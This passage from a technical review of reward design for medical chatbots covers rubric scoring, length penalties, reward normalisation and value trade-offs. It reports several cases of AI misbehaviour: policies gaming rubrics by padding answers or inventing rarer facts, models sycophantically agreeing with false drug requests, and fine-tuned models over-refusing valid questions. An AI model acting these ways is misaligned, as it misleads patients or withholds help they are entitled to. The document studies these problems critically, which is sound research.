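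Even well-worded pitfalls are usually a minority of checklist items. They make up 13% of the items in Gunjal's medical data. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, about 76% of HealthBench's items check for the presence of something and 22.5% for its absence. In the paper's own rubrics, 90% check for presence and 9% for absence. Because most items reward including something, a policy trained on such lists usually scores higher by saying more.

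### Stopping the policy from collecting points

The Baichuan team saw answers grow as the policy tried to "cover everything". Its remedy was a bonus for brevity, which an answer can receive only if its rubric score is already good:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{\text{length}}}$$

An answer of 400 tokens gets a bonus of 0.20, and one of 1,600 tokens gets 0.10. On a rubric scored from 0 to 1, that difference can equal the value of a whole item. The bonus applies only when the group's scores pass a quality threshold, so the policy can't earn it with a short, poor answer. In the developer's tests, answers became shorter while scores on a sample of HealthBench kept rising.

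*Baichuan-M2* is unclear about which answers qualify for the bonus for being short. Its text refers to the 80th percentile of the group's scores, which would limit the bonus to roughly the best fifth of answers. Its formula uses the 20th percentile, so about four-fifths could receive the bonus, including many mediocre answers.

Brevity did not prevent invented facts. *Baichuan-M3* explains that once the earlier model met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which made invented facts more likely. The team therefore added the claim-by-claim verifier described earlier. A rubric can't anticipate every false statement that a model might add.

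#### Caps and density at Alibaba

To stop the keyword-stuffing described earlier, Xu and colleagues put a cap on points and added a penalty for padding.

The cap applies to important items and to "highlights", which reward deeper insight, such as explaining how a disease develops. Each category of these items can earn only up to a fixed number of points, and together they can earn at most twice what the answer earned on essential items. An answer to the warfarin question that never warned about the combination would therefore get nothing for suggesting paracetamol or listing the signs of bleeding. The capped categories appear to include safety, so further warnings may stop earning points once an answer reaches the limit.

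To penalise padding, the system extracts key information units from a reference answer. These are important terms, action verbs and numbers. It then calculates

$$S_{\text{balance}} = \frac{\text{rubric points}}{\text{length} \,/\, \text{number of key units}}$$

Suppose an answer earns 10 points and contains 20 key units in 400 words. It averages 20 words per key unit, so its balance score is 10/20, or 0.5. If the policy pads the answer to 800 words without adding anything new, the score falls to 0.25.

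But an answer with 5 points and 10 key units in 100 words also scores 0.5. The policy could therefore drop half the useful content without lowering its score, if it also cut three-quarters of the words. Explaining a medical term in everyday language would also lower the score, because it adds many words and few key units. This is a poor incentive for a chatbot used mostly by patients.

#### More reward for beating other models

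Xu and colleagues also compare each answer's rubric score with the average score of several strong reference models on the same question. If the answer scores above the average, the system multiplies the difference by a scaling factor and adds the result to the average. Otherwise, the score stays the same. For example, if the average is 0.6 and the factor is 2, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.8, while a score of 0.5 doesn't change.

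This is meant to encourage the policy to outperform the models it learns from. If the rubric were the only reward and every answer in a group beat the average, the factor would double all the gaps between answers, and GRPO would cancel this when dividing by the standard deviation. The scaling therefore matters mainly when only some answers beat the average, or when the system adds the rubric score to other rewards. It also amplifies any points the judge mistakenly gave to a high-scoring answer.

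### Do rubrics need different weights?

*ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, drops the weights. Its rubrics contain only positive items, all worth the same. The judge marks each item correct (1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the score is the average of these marks, apart from a penalty for excessive length. The rubric's author doesn't have to predict mistakes, because the judge can mark any item wrong.

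In the warfarin example, the rubric has four positive items. The short answer has two correct and two missing, for an average of 0.5. The long answer has three correct, but the judge should mark the bleeding item wrong because the advice about food contradicts the warning, so its average is also 0.5. Every rubric has two further items, one for factual correctness and one for appropriateness, and these break the tie. If the short answer passes both, its score rises to 0.67. The long answer fails on factual correctness, so it can score no more than 0.33.

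To build the rubrics, Zhu and colleagues had three language models from different companies each propose 20 to 30 items for a question. A fourth model removed errors and grouped items with the same meaning, and the team kept only those that all three had proposed. They trained a four-billion-parameter policy on 5,166 questions, adding one component at a time:

| Training | HealthBench Hard | Average of six medical tests | Following instructions |
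|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 |
| Rubrics from GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.0 | 48.9 | 82.3 |
| Rubrics all three models agreed on | 32.7 | 49.3 | 45.3 |
| With "missing" and "wrong" separated | 36.4 | 51.5 | 44.4 |
| With a tie-breaking judge | 39.0 | 51.8 | 74.7 |

Separating "missing" from "wrong" raised the score on HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult questions, by nearly four points and the medical average by more than two. This supports penalizing a false statement more than an omission.

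The scores on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, are harder to explain. The agreed rubrics cut the score almost in half, and the tie-breaking judge restored most of it. This judge compares answers only when all eight in a group have exactly the same reward, and it produced a usable preference in 90 of the run's roughly 15,500 groups, or about 0.6%. So few groups are unlikely to have caused a gain of 30 points. Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs may explain much of the change, and perhaps some of the smaller gains too.

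The final model scored 39.0 on HealthBench Hard, slightly above InfiMed-ORBIT's 37.3. InfiMed-ORBIT uses weighted positive and negative items and trained on 28,000 samples. Equal weights therefore look competitive, but the two systems differ in many other ways, and no run in the paper changes only the weights.

Gunjal and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. When they removed the importance labels, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. The difference may be noise, since what looks like the same setup, with labels, scored 35.9% elsewhere in their paper. In Alibaba's tests, by contrast, rubrics ranked answers more accurately when essential and pitfall items counted double.

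Equal weights may work better for ConRub-Med than elsewhere because an item that three models proposed independently is probably central to the question. Weights would matter less once trivial items are removed. But benchmark averages can also hide the cases where weights matter most. In a ten-item rubric with equal weights, an answer loses as many points for omitting the ice pack as for omitting the bleeding warning. Only a few questions may contain an item whose omission could kill someone, so those questions may have little effect on the average.

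### Training the standards into a reward model

Rubric judging takes a lot of computation. ConRub-Med's judge has to give about 92 verdicts for each question, because it checks eight answers against an average of 11.5 items each. Alibaba reduced the computation by training an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate its rubric scoring, which brought the time below 200 milliseconds.

*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics only to prepare training data for a reward model. The team, from Shanghai Mingpin Medical Data Technology, starts with a grid of quality dimensions (such as diagnostic reasoning), situations (such as emergency triage) and medical disciplines (such as paediatrics). A language model writes questions and rubrics for each combination. The team then collects good, middling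 and poor answers, and a strong language model scores them against the rubrics.

The reward model learns from these examples. During reinforcement learning, it takes a question, an answer and a general description of one dimension, and returns a score for that dimension. No judge has to consult a checklist for the question. The system then adds the scores without weights.

#### The geometric constraint

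A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. In this method, one arrow represents the question together with the description of a dimension, such as medication safety, and its direction serves as an axis. Each answer's arrow can be split into a part along that axis and a part that points away from it.

Training pushes the model to satisfy two conditions. Better answers should reach further along the axis, and they should stray less to the side. The penalty is

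$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,L_{\text{along}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{sideways}}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two conditions. Each part compares the good answer with the middling one and the middling one with the poor one, using the same logistic penalty as a Bradley–Terry model. If the three answers reach 3, 2 and 1 along the axis, for instance, each gap of 1 gives a penalty of 0.31, so $L_{\text{along}}$ is 0.62. Widening the gaps lowers it.

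The constraint's formula contains nothing medical and would work equally well for non-medical subjects, although Jin and colleagues say it turns the logic of clinical thinking into mathematics. The medical knowledge comes from the rubrics and from the model that ranked the example answers. The team made some of the poor answers by putting errors into good ones, for instance by changing a dose. A reward model that detects these planted errors may still miss errors that occur naturally.

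#### Results without a comparison

The trained policy, with 32 billion parameters, scored 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on its hard subset, which Jin and colleagues report as improvements of 45% and 85% over the starting model. They also fine-tuned the policy on the best example answers, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward model alone.

They also claim that the geometric constraint works significantly better than ordinary reward modelling, and that the method cuts expert labour by more than 90%. They don't report scores for a version without the constraint or the number of hours experts worked, so readers can't check either claim. The reduction in labour is plausible, because experts only define and validate the standards and don't label thousands of answers.

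When a guideline changes, a reward model may need new examples and retraining, while a written checklist needs only an edit. Jin and colleagues plan to work on real-time guideline updates.

### Who should write the checklist?

Physicians know which omissions are dangerous, but they can't write rubrics for tens of thousands of training questions, so the Baichuan team has them produce the initial examples. They choose the dimensions to assess, select the best items from a language model's suggestions and give each item a weight from −10 to 10. Language models expand these examples into a larger collection, which the team uses to train a rubric generator. During practice consultations with a simulated patient, the generator writes new items as the conversation develops.

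To test the generator, the team compared its items with those that experts had selected for 100 cases, and reported 92.7% consistency. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because items counted as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension. Two items about drug safety could match even if they required different advice. The team also relied on GPT-4.1 to match the items. The experts had chosen their items from a language model's suggestions, so the test can't show what they would have written themselves.

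Gunjal and colleagues measured the effect on training. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
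| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics generated without a reference answer did 2.8 points worse than the physicians' rubrics and only 0.3 points better than comparing answers directly with a reference. Rubrics generated with a reference answer did 1.1 points better than the physicians', but that difference could be noise. The choice of generator also matters, since GPT-4o reached 34.2% without a reference, on a slightly larger training set.

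These figures suggest that expert knowledge can come from a good reference answer as well as from the rubric, but the rubric then depends on that answer being right. One of Gunjal's published examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, so the rubric lists that amount as an essential item. If the figure were wrong, every correct answer would lose points.

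Alibaba also uses language models to produce the reference answers. For simple questions, Xu and colleagues sample several strong models and keep the points the models agree on. When the models disagree too much, the system searches medical databases and builds an answer from the evidence. This reduces the number of searches, but the system won't search if all the models make the same error. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, and add that requiring agreement can discard a useful item that only one model produced.

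Agreement removes irrelevant items. In a blind comparison on 17 questions, two medical experts judged 99.3% of ConRub-Med's items clinically relevant, compared with 86 to 87% of those from a single model. The experts rated only the items they saw, so the study doesn't show how many important items were missing. Zhu and colleagues also cite a separate benchmark, RubricBench, as evidence of a substantial gap between experts' rubrics and generated ones, but don't give the size of the gap.

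Alibaba's tests show where generated rubrics fall short. The team checked how often the rubrics ranked pairs of answers in the same order as human annotators did, and grouped the results by the fault involved. The percentages below are calculated from the published ratios of correct to incorrect rankings.

| Fault | Ratio | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstands what the user wants | 4.74 | 83% |
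| Leaves out a core point | 3.30 | 77% |
| Medical risk, such as a missing medication warning | 1.25 | 56% |
| Main claims contradict each other | 1.00 | 50% |
| Lesser claims contradict each other | 0.50 | 33% |

Rubrics are good at detecting answers that miss the point, but for medical risks they do little better than chance. For contradictions between minor claims, they ranked most pairs in the wrong order, perhaps because an answer that makes two incompatible claims can satisfy more items. The paper doesn't report how many pairs each category covers, and some of the ratios may be based on only a few. Even so, a physician's work on a rubric is probably most useful for medication warnings.

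## Where do the dimensions pull against each other?

A change that improves a medical answer on one dimension can make it worse on another. Some of these conflicts are inherent. A 50-word answer can't describe twenty side effects, and a chatbot that isn't allowed to name diseases can't tell a user which one is likely. Other conflicts arise because the model lacks knowledge or a score measures the wrong thing, and a better model or score could improve both dimensions.

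The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no dimension can improve unless another gets worse. To improve a model that is on the front, a developer has to choose which dimension to make worse. Nobody can observe the front directly, but if a new version beats the old one on every dimension, the old one wasn't on it.

### Completeness against accuracy

Suppose a user asks about the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug. A short answer correctly lists nausea, diarrhoea and low vitamin B12. A longer answer adds the most important warning, which is about lactic acidosis (a rare but dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), but it also makes one false claim by repeating the myth that metformin damages the kidneys.

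The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each claim is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of containing no error, and one with twenty has a 36% chance. The risk probably rises faster than this, because an answer that has covered the common facts can only add rarer ones, which models are more likely to get wrong. This may be why Alibaba's annotators preferred short answers when they judged correctness and long ones when they judged completeness.

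QuarkMed's developers met the conflict when they compared two training methods. Li and colleagues tested GRPO against Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs and uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the better answer to question $q$ and $y_l$ the worse one, the penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

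where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy now gives to an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed scaling factor. The penalty falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. DPO learned only from the best- and worst-scoring answers to each prompt, while GRPO learned from all eight.

| Dimension | DeepSeek-R1 | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
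| Honesty (out of 3) | 2.24 | 2.16 | 2.40 |
| Comprehensiveness (out of 3) | 2.60 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| Harmlessness (out of 3) | 2.76 | 2.72 | 2.88 |
| Logic (out of 3) | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.82 |
| Formatting (out of 3) | 2.92 | 2.88 | 2.94 |
| Relevance (out of 3) | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Overall (out of 5) | 3.60 | 3.49 | 3.84 |

Li and colleagues label DeepSeek-R1 the "baseline", but it is another company's much larger model, so it is almost certainly included for comparison and is not the model they started from. The table therefore doesn't show that GRPO raised QuarkMed's honesty from 2.24 to 2.40. Showing that would require QuarkMed's scores from before this round of training.

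GRPO scored 0.24 higher than DPO on honesty and 0.16 lower on comprehensiveness, the only dimension on which DPO scored higher. DeepSeek-R1 falls between them on both, so across the three models honesty rises as comprehensiveness falls. Length may be one reason. If the best-scoring answer to a prompt was usually longer than the worst, DPO's training pairs would have taught the policy to write more. The report gives no answer lengths to check this against.

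The test was probably small. All eighteen scores out of 3 are multiples of 0.02, which is what averaging whole marks over 50 answers would produce. With 50 answers, GRPO would lead DPO on honesty by 12 marks in total and trail DeepSeek-R1 on comprehensiveness by only 2.

In Alibaba's later model, however, honesty and completeness improved together. Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with several rewards, put on a common scale, raised honesty from 0.770 to 0.830 and completeness from 0.165 to 0.225. Answers also grew by about a third. If the scores are shares of answers that passed, they are consistent with a test of 200 questions in which 12 more answers passed on each measure. The earlier version was therefore probably not on the Pareto front, though gains on a test this small could be due to chance.

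Better knowledge is one way to improve both dimensions. If the accuracy of each claim rises from 95% to 99%, an answer with twenty claims has an 82% chance of being free of errors, which is higher than the chance for a ten-claim answer at 95%. Li and colleagues saw a gain of this kind when QuarkMed could draw on outside medical knowledge during an exam. Its accuracy rose from 55.7% to 76.4% on questions with several correct options, where a candidate has to find the right ones and leave out the wrong ones. They report that retrieved documents helped most with uncommon subjects and recently changed warnings, which are the facts a longer answer is likely to add.

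Much of this conflict, then, comes from weak knowledge. The rest comes from the reader's limited time and attention, since a reader can miss the one side effect that matters in a list of twenty, even if all twenty are correct.

### Users' approval against accuracy

A user writes that her blood pressure is normal now, so she has stopped taking her tablets. One reply congratulates her. Another correctly explains that the readings may be normal because of the tablets, and that she should speak to her doctor before stopping. The first reply is more likely to earn a "like".

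Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, describes it as helpfulness taken to an extreme, because assuming that the user is right makes an answer seem more helpful. Someone who already knew the correct answer could penalise a sycophantic one, but people usually consult a medical chatbot because they don't know the answer.

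#### Alibaba's like and dislike reward

Xu and colleagues tested their model with and without a reward learned from users' clicks, after cleaning the clicks as described earlier.

| Version | Honesty | Relevance | Completeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.770 | 0.940 | 0.165 | 425 |
| Trained without the click reward | 0.830 | 0.935 | 0.225 | 573 |
| Trained with the click reward | 0.779 | 0.940 | 0.206 | 412 |

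Adding the reward cancelled 85% of the gain in honesty and about a third of the gain in completeness. Xu and colleagues stress that the version with user feedback beat the baseline on honesty, but the margin was 0.009, or about two answers in 200.

The fall from 0.830 to 0.779 may be partly due to chance. The score in the last row is consistent with 155 correct answers out of 199 questions, compared with 166 out of 200 without the click reward. Two equally accurate versions, tested on separate samples of this size, would differ by at least this much about one time in five.

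Answers became 28% shorter when the team added the reward. This is surprising, because the longer answer was preferred in every training pair built from likes that the team examined. Perhaps the attempt to balance lengths overcorrected, or the pairs built from dislikes had more influence. The shorter answers were no more accurate, so this can't be the conflict between completeness and accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also ran a live test:

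| Measure | Baseline group | Experimental group |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 63.96% | 70.18% |
| Users who rephrased their question | 28.11% | 28.11% |
| Users who clicked like or dislike | 1.33% | 1.41% |
| Share of that feedback that was positive | 57.14% | 58.46% |

The paper credits these gains to its method for learning from user feedback, which suggests the experimental group saw the version with the click reward. But it doesn't specify which version either group saw. If the baseline group used the model from before reinforcement learning, the improvement could come from any of the other rewards.

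Xu and colleagues treat completion as a sign that users will return, but they don't define it. If it means reaching the end of an answer, shorter answers would raise it automatically. The share of users who rephrased their question didn't change, although better answers should reduce the need to ask again. They call the test large-scale without giving its size, and the figure of 58.46% could come from as few as 65 users, 38 of them satisfied. They report no honesty score from the live test, so the higher completion rate may have come with more errors.

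#### Models that agree against their own knowledge

Better medical knowledge would not necessarily prevent sycophancy. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five language models for information that the models could recognise as false. A typical request was to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that the models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly.

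GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and the small Llama 3 model complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 model did best, refusing 21. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not apply to current models.

Changing the instructions helped. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests. When they also prompted it to recall the facts about the drugs first, it refused 47 and gave the right reason. GPT-4o could already recall the facts, but by default it did what the user asked. Prompting for the facts isn't a general solution, though, because somebody has to know in advance which facts a user will get wrong.

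Ghosh and colleagues tested medical sycophancy on a wider range of models, but their measure makes the results hard to interpret. They scored each answer by how closely its wording matched a correct reference, minus how closely it matched a reference that agreed with the user. In widely used languages, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.060 and three specialised medical models scored between 0.017 and 0.033. These scores are all close to zero, which could mean that the models often half-agreed with the user, or that the measure barely distinguishes "this is safe" from "this is not safe" because the two sentences share most of their words.

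#### Does a warmer tone cause errors?

Alibaba's annotators count empathy as a merit, and the best-liked answers in Meta's experiment came from friendly, supportive conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether warmth itself affects accuracy. They took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations with chatbots and rewrote each reply in a warmer style while keeping its content. They then fine-tuned five language models on the warmer replies and compared each with its original on questions with known answers.

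The warm versions had error rates 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical exam questions in MedQA. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.) The gap was larger when users revealed something about themselves. In one analysis it was 6.8 points on plain questions and 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. When users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the gap was 12.1 points. People often consult a medical chatbot when they are upset or have misunderstood something, so tests on plain exam questions would miss much of the problem.

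Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. Four of the five models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so training hadn't erased their knowledge. The warm answers were shorter, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. The most telling check was to train two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Depending on the test, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the original models to 13 points below.

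Li and colleagues report that training QuarkMed for checkable reasoning sometimes made its answers less empathetic or less brief unless the team also rewarded those qualities.

Warmth and accuracy are still compatible in principle. A chatbot can tell the woman with high blood pressure that many people feel the same way about their tablets, and then explain why stopping is risky. The warm training replies kept the content of the originals, so they didn't teach new falsehoods. A likely explanation for the drop in accuracy is that people who write warmly also tend to soften or avoid corrections, and the models learned both habits together. Training on warm replies that firmly correct the user might separate them, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this.

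User approval is harder to reconcile with the user's interests when the helpful answer is unwelcome. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, a 2026 paper on therapy, gives the example of a patient who asks whether he could have caught HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic chatbot may take the fear seriously, list unlikely ways it could come true and add soothing words. The patient may well like that answer, but it confirms the fear that treatment is meant to disprove. The example is part of an argument about how chatbots may affect patients, not a trial result. Even so, this part of the conflict is inherent in rewarding approval, because more medical knowledge would not make a user click "like" on an answer he doesn't want to hear.

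### Caution against helpfulness

Training a model to resist false requests can make it refuse reasonable ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and the small Llama 3 model's rose from 30% to 99%. But the trained models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 valid requests, respectively. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance because the models explained their refusals. A medical chatbot that refused a quarter or more of reasonable questions would frustrate its users, although 20 requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

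Besides refusing to answer, an overly cautious chatbot can qualify every statement or tell every user to see a doctor. When that advice appears under every answer, users can't tell when it is urgent.

#### Where to set the threshold

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Let $p$ be the chance that a user has an emergency, $M$ the harm of missing one and $A$ the harm of a needless trip to hospital. Sending the user to hospital does less harm on average when

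$$p > \frac{A}{A+M}$$

If missing an emergency is 49 times as harmful as a needless trip, the threshold is 1/50, so the chatbot should send anyone with more than a 2% chance of an emergency to emergency care. Most of those people will not have one. If the chatbot's estimates of $p$ stay the same, lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. This trade-off remains as long as symptoms leave any doubt.

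But a model can also be bad at both. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. The next month, *Nature Medicine* published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested the chatbot. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the team presented each in 16 variations, for 960 responses. The newsletter youcanknowthings, in *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*, lists the four levels of advice: stay at home, make a routine appointment, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department now.

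The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. According to Medical Economics, it also recommended a doctor's visit in nearly 65% of the non-urgent cases, where home care would have been enough. It did best on moderately urgent cases. Some summaries confuse these results, such as Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), which describes the chatbot as most error-prone in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%). Those percentages are almost certainly the shares it got right, since they equal 100% minus the error rates of 65% and 52%.

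Suppose 20 of 1,000 users have an emergency and 500 need no medical care. At the study's rates, the chatbot would direct about 10 of the 20 to care that was too slow and send about 325 of the 500 to a doctor unnecessarily. Ramaswamy and colleagues designed the cases as a stress test, so the rates among ordinary users may well be lower.

#### Why both errors can happen together

No single threshold would correct these results. Making all the advice one level more urgent would help people with emergencies but send even more people with minor complaints to a doctor, and making it one level less urgent would do the reverse. The chatbot has to get better at telling urgent cases from minor ones, which would reduce both kinds of error.

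One reviewer of the study, in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), attributes the tendency towards mid-level advice to the mix of cases in the training data. A badly designed reward could produce the same pattern. For example, the four levels of advice could be numbered 1 to 4 in order of urgency, with a penalty equal to the square of the distance from the correct level. If a case is equally likely to be a 1 or a 4, recommending level 1 or 4 gives an average penalty of 4.5, while recommending level 2 or 3 gives 2.5. The policy would learn to recommend mid-level care, which is wrong in both cases. A penalty that treated a missed emergency as far worse than a needless trip would favour level 4. The study can't show whether anything like this happened in ChatGPT Health's training.

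Missing knowledge explains only part of the failure. Ramaswamy told Digital Health, in *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, that the chatbot did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions but struggled when the danger was less obvious. In some cases, though, its written analysis identified the danger and its advice ignored it. In an example from DHInsights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026), the chatbot explained the danger of a patient's signs of early respiratory failure, then gave the wrong advice. QuarkMed's consistency reward targets this kind of mistake by comparing a model's reasoning with its final summary.

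The chatbot was also easily swayed by how a case was presented. When the description played down the symptoms, its advice shifted towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If it would otherwise give the less urgent advice 10% of the time, an odds ratio that large would raise the share to about 57%. This resembles sycophancy, because the chatbot accepts someone's reassuring account over the clinical signs. A patient who hopes that his chest pain is nothing may play down his symptoms in the same way.

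Unnecessary refusals can also come from poor training data. In OpenAI's experiment, described earlier, the model trained on written rules avoided most of the needless refusals made by the model trained on annotators' safety ratings. But it also let through slightly more disallowed content, so a small trade-off remained.

### Content rules against usefulness

A user who has had a burning pain behind the breastbone after meals for two weeks asks what it is and which hospital department to visit. A chatbot that isn't allowed to diagnose could comply by replying that it can't say and that the user should see a doctor, but this would answer neither question.

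In China, patients often choose a hospital department themselves, and to choose well they need some idea of what is wrong. Xu and colleagues list missing guidance on departments as one reason users dislike an answer. The click reward can therefore push the policy towards naming a disease, which their expert checklists ban.

Careful wording of the rule on diagnosis removes much of the conflict. If the rule only forbids presenting a diagnosis as certain, a chatbot could say that acid reflux often causes this kind of pain, that a gastroenterologist can confirm it, and that pain which spreads to the arm or comes on with exercise needs emergency care because it may come from the heart. This tells the user where to seek care and when it is urgent, without claiming to know the cause. A rule against naming any disease would forbid even the warning about the heart.

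But the checker has to apply the narrower rule correctly. If it marks every named disease as a violation, the policy will learn the broader rule, even if the developers wrote the narrower one. This part of the conflict comes from poor measurement, so a more accurate checker would reduce it.

Requests for prescriptions leave less room for compromise. A woman who has had several bladder infections recognises the symptoms and asks which antibiotic to take and at what dose. The chatbot may have the correct information about the usual treatment, but if it isn't allowed to prescribe, it can only explain the options in general terms and direct her to someone who can. If she can't reach a doctor until after the weekend, the delay leaves her worse off, however the chatbot words its answer.

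A ban on diagnoses would withhold more correct ones as the model became more capable. At QuarkMed's 86% accuracy in its developer's diagnosis tests, a ban that suppressed every diagnosis would withhold 86 correct ones for every 14 wrong ones. At 99% accuracy, it would withhold 99 correct ones for every wrong one. Greater ability eases the conflict between completeness and accuracy, but it worsens the conflict between helpfulness and compliance, which strengthens the case for relaxing the rule.

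The main argument for keeping the rule is that accuracy on written cases doesn't show how well a model would do with real users. Test cases usually contain the facts needed for a diagnosis, but people describing their own symptoms leave things out. A better model can ask about allergies, pregnancy and other medicines, but it can't examine an abdomen or take a urine sample. A prescription can also affect people other than the patient, because overuse of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread.

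It is unclear how much the ban on diagnosis reduces the model's usefulness in practice. Xu and colleagues don't compare versions of their model trained with and without the ban, and the dislikes they collected can't show whether users needed a diagnosis or just wanted a more definite answer.

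## How are the scores put on one scale and weighted?

Suppose a medical chatbot writes four answers to one question. A reward model scores each answer's honesty (medical accuracy), and a program scores its format as 1 if correct and 0 if not. The simplest way to combine the two scores is to add them. The table shows this raw sum and two alternatives explained below.

| Answer | Honesty | Format | Raw sum | Standardised sum | Standardised, honesty weighted 3 |
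|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.58 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| C | 0.55 | 1 | 1.55 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −2.0 | −4.0 |

In the raw sum, the most accurate answer, A, ranks third by a wide margin and falls below the group's average, so GRPO would make it less likely. Format counts for more than accuracy, though nobody chose this, because the format scores differ by a whole point while the honesty scores all lie within 0.12 of each other. Honesty would need a weight above 25 for A to overtake B.

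The usual fix for this scale mismatch is to standardise each score by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose that over a large sample of answers, honesty averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and format averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A's honesty score then becomes +1.4 and its format score −1, for a total of 0.4.

B still leads after standardising, but A is now slightly above the group's average. A takes the lead only if honesty's weight is above 2.5. Standardising removes the effect of arbitrary differences in units, so each weight reflects how much the developer cares about that dimension.

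### Freezing the scale

A developer could recalculate the averages and standard deviations for every batch of answers. But the policy changes quickly early in training, so the same answer might earn a different score from one step to the next. Xu and colleagues therefore measure them once, on answers that their fine-tuned model writes to validation questions before reinforcement learning begins. They keep these values for the whole run:

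$$\tilde r_k = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k},\, -\delta,\, \delta\right)$$

Here $r_k$ is the raw score from reward $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its frozen average and standard deviation. The clip limits extreme values to a range such as −5 to 5. A score of zero always means that an answer is as good as the average answer before training.

Standardising can exaggerate the effect of rare features on the score. Suppose a reward gives 1 for including a table and 0 otherwise, and only 1% of the starting model's answers include one. The standard deviation is then about 0.1, so an answer with a table scores 9.9, which the clip reduces to 5, and an answer without one scores −0.1. Adding a table would then be worth as much as raising honesty by 0.25 on the scale above, which is twice the gap between A and D. Alibaba's actual table reward also penalises overuse, but developers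 who standardise a rare feature should probably give it a small weight.

The gains in honesty and completeness reported earlier for Alibaba's normalised rewards don't show how much normalising helped, because the comparison was with a model that hadn't had this training. *Two is better than one* (2026) isolates the effect of scale better, though not in medicine. It describes training a language model on two rewards, one for agreement among its answers and one for its certainty. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising them, certainty affected the model about ten times as strongly as agreement, which had almost no influence, and accuracy suffered.

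### Normalising inside each group

Another option is to standardise each reward within the group of answers to one question, then add the results. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, calculate the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$. They then rescale the results across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

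Normalising each reward separately preserves information that ordinary GRPO loses. Suppose each question has two answers, scored by pass-or-fail rewards for accuracy and format. On the first question, the better answer passes only on accuracy, while on the second it passes on both. The other answer fails both tests each time. GRPO produces the same advantages for the two questions because it divides by the size of the gap between the answers' total rewards. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large for the second question. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, shows that separate normalising can also preserve differences between answers with equal totals, which a plain sum hides.

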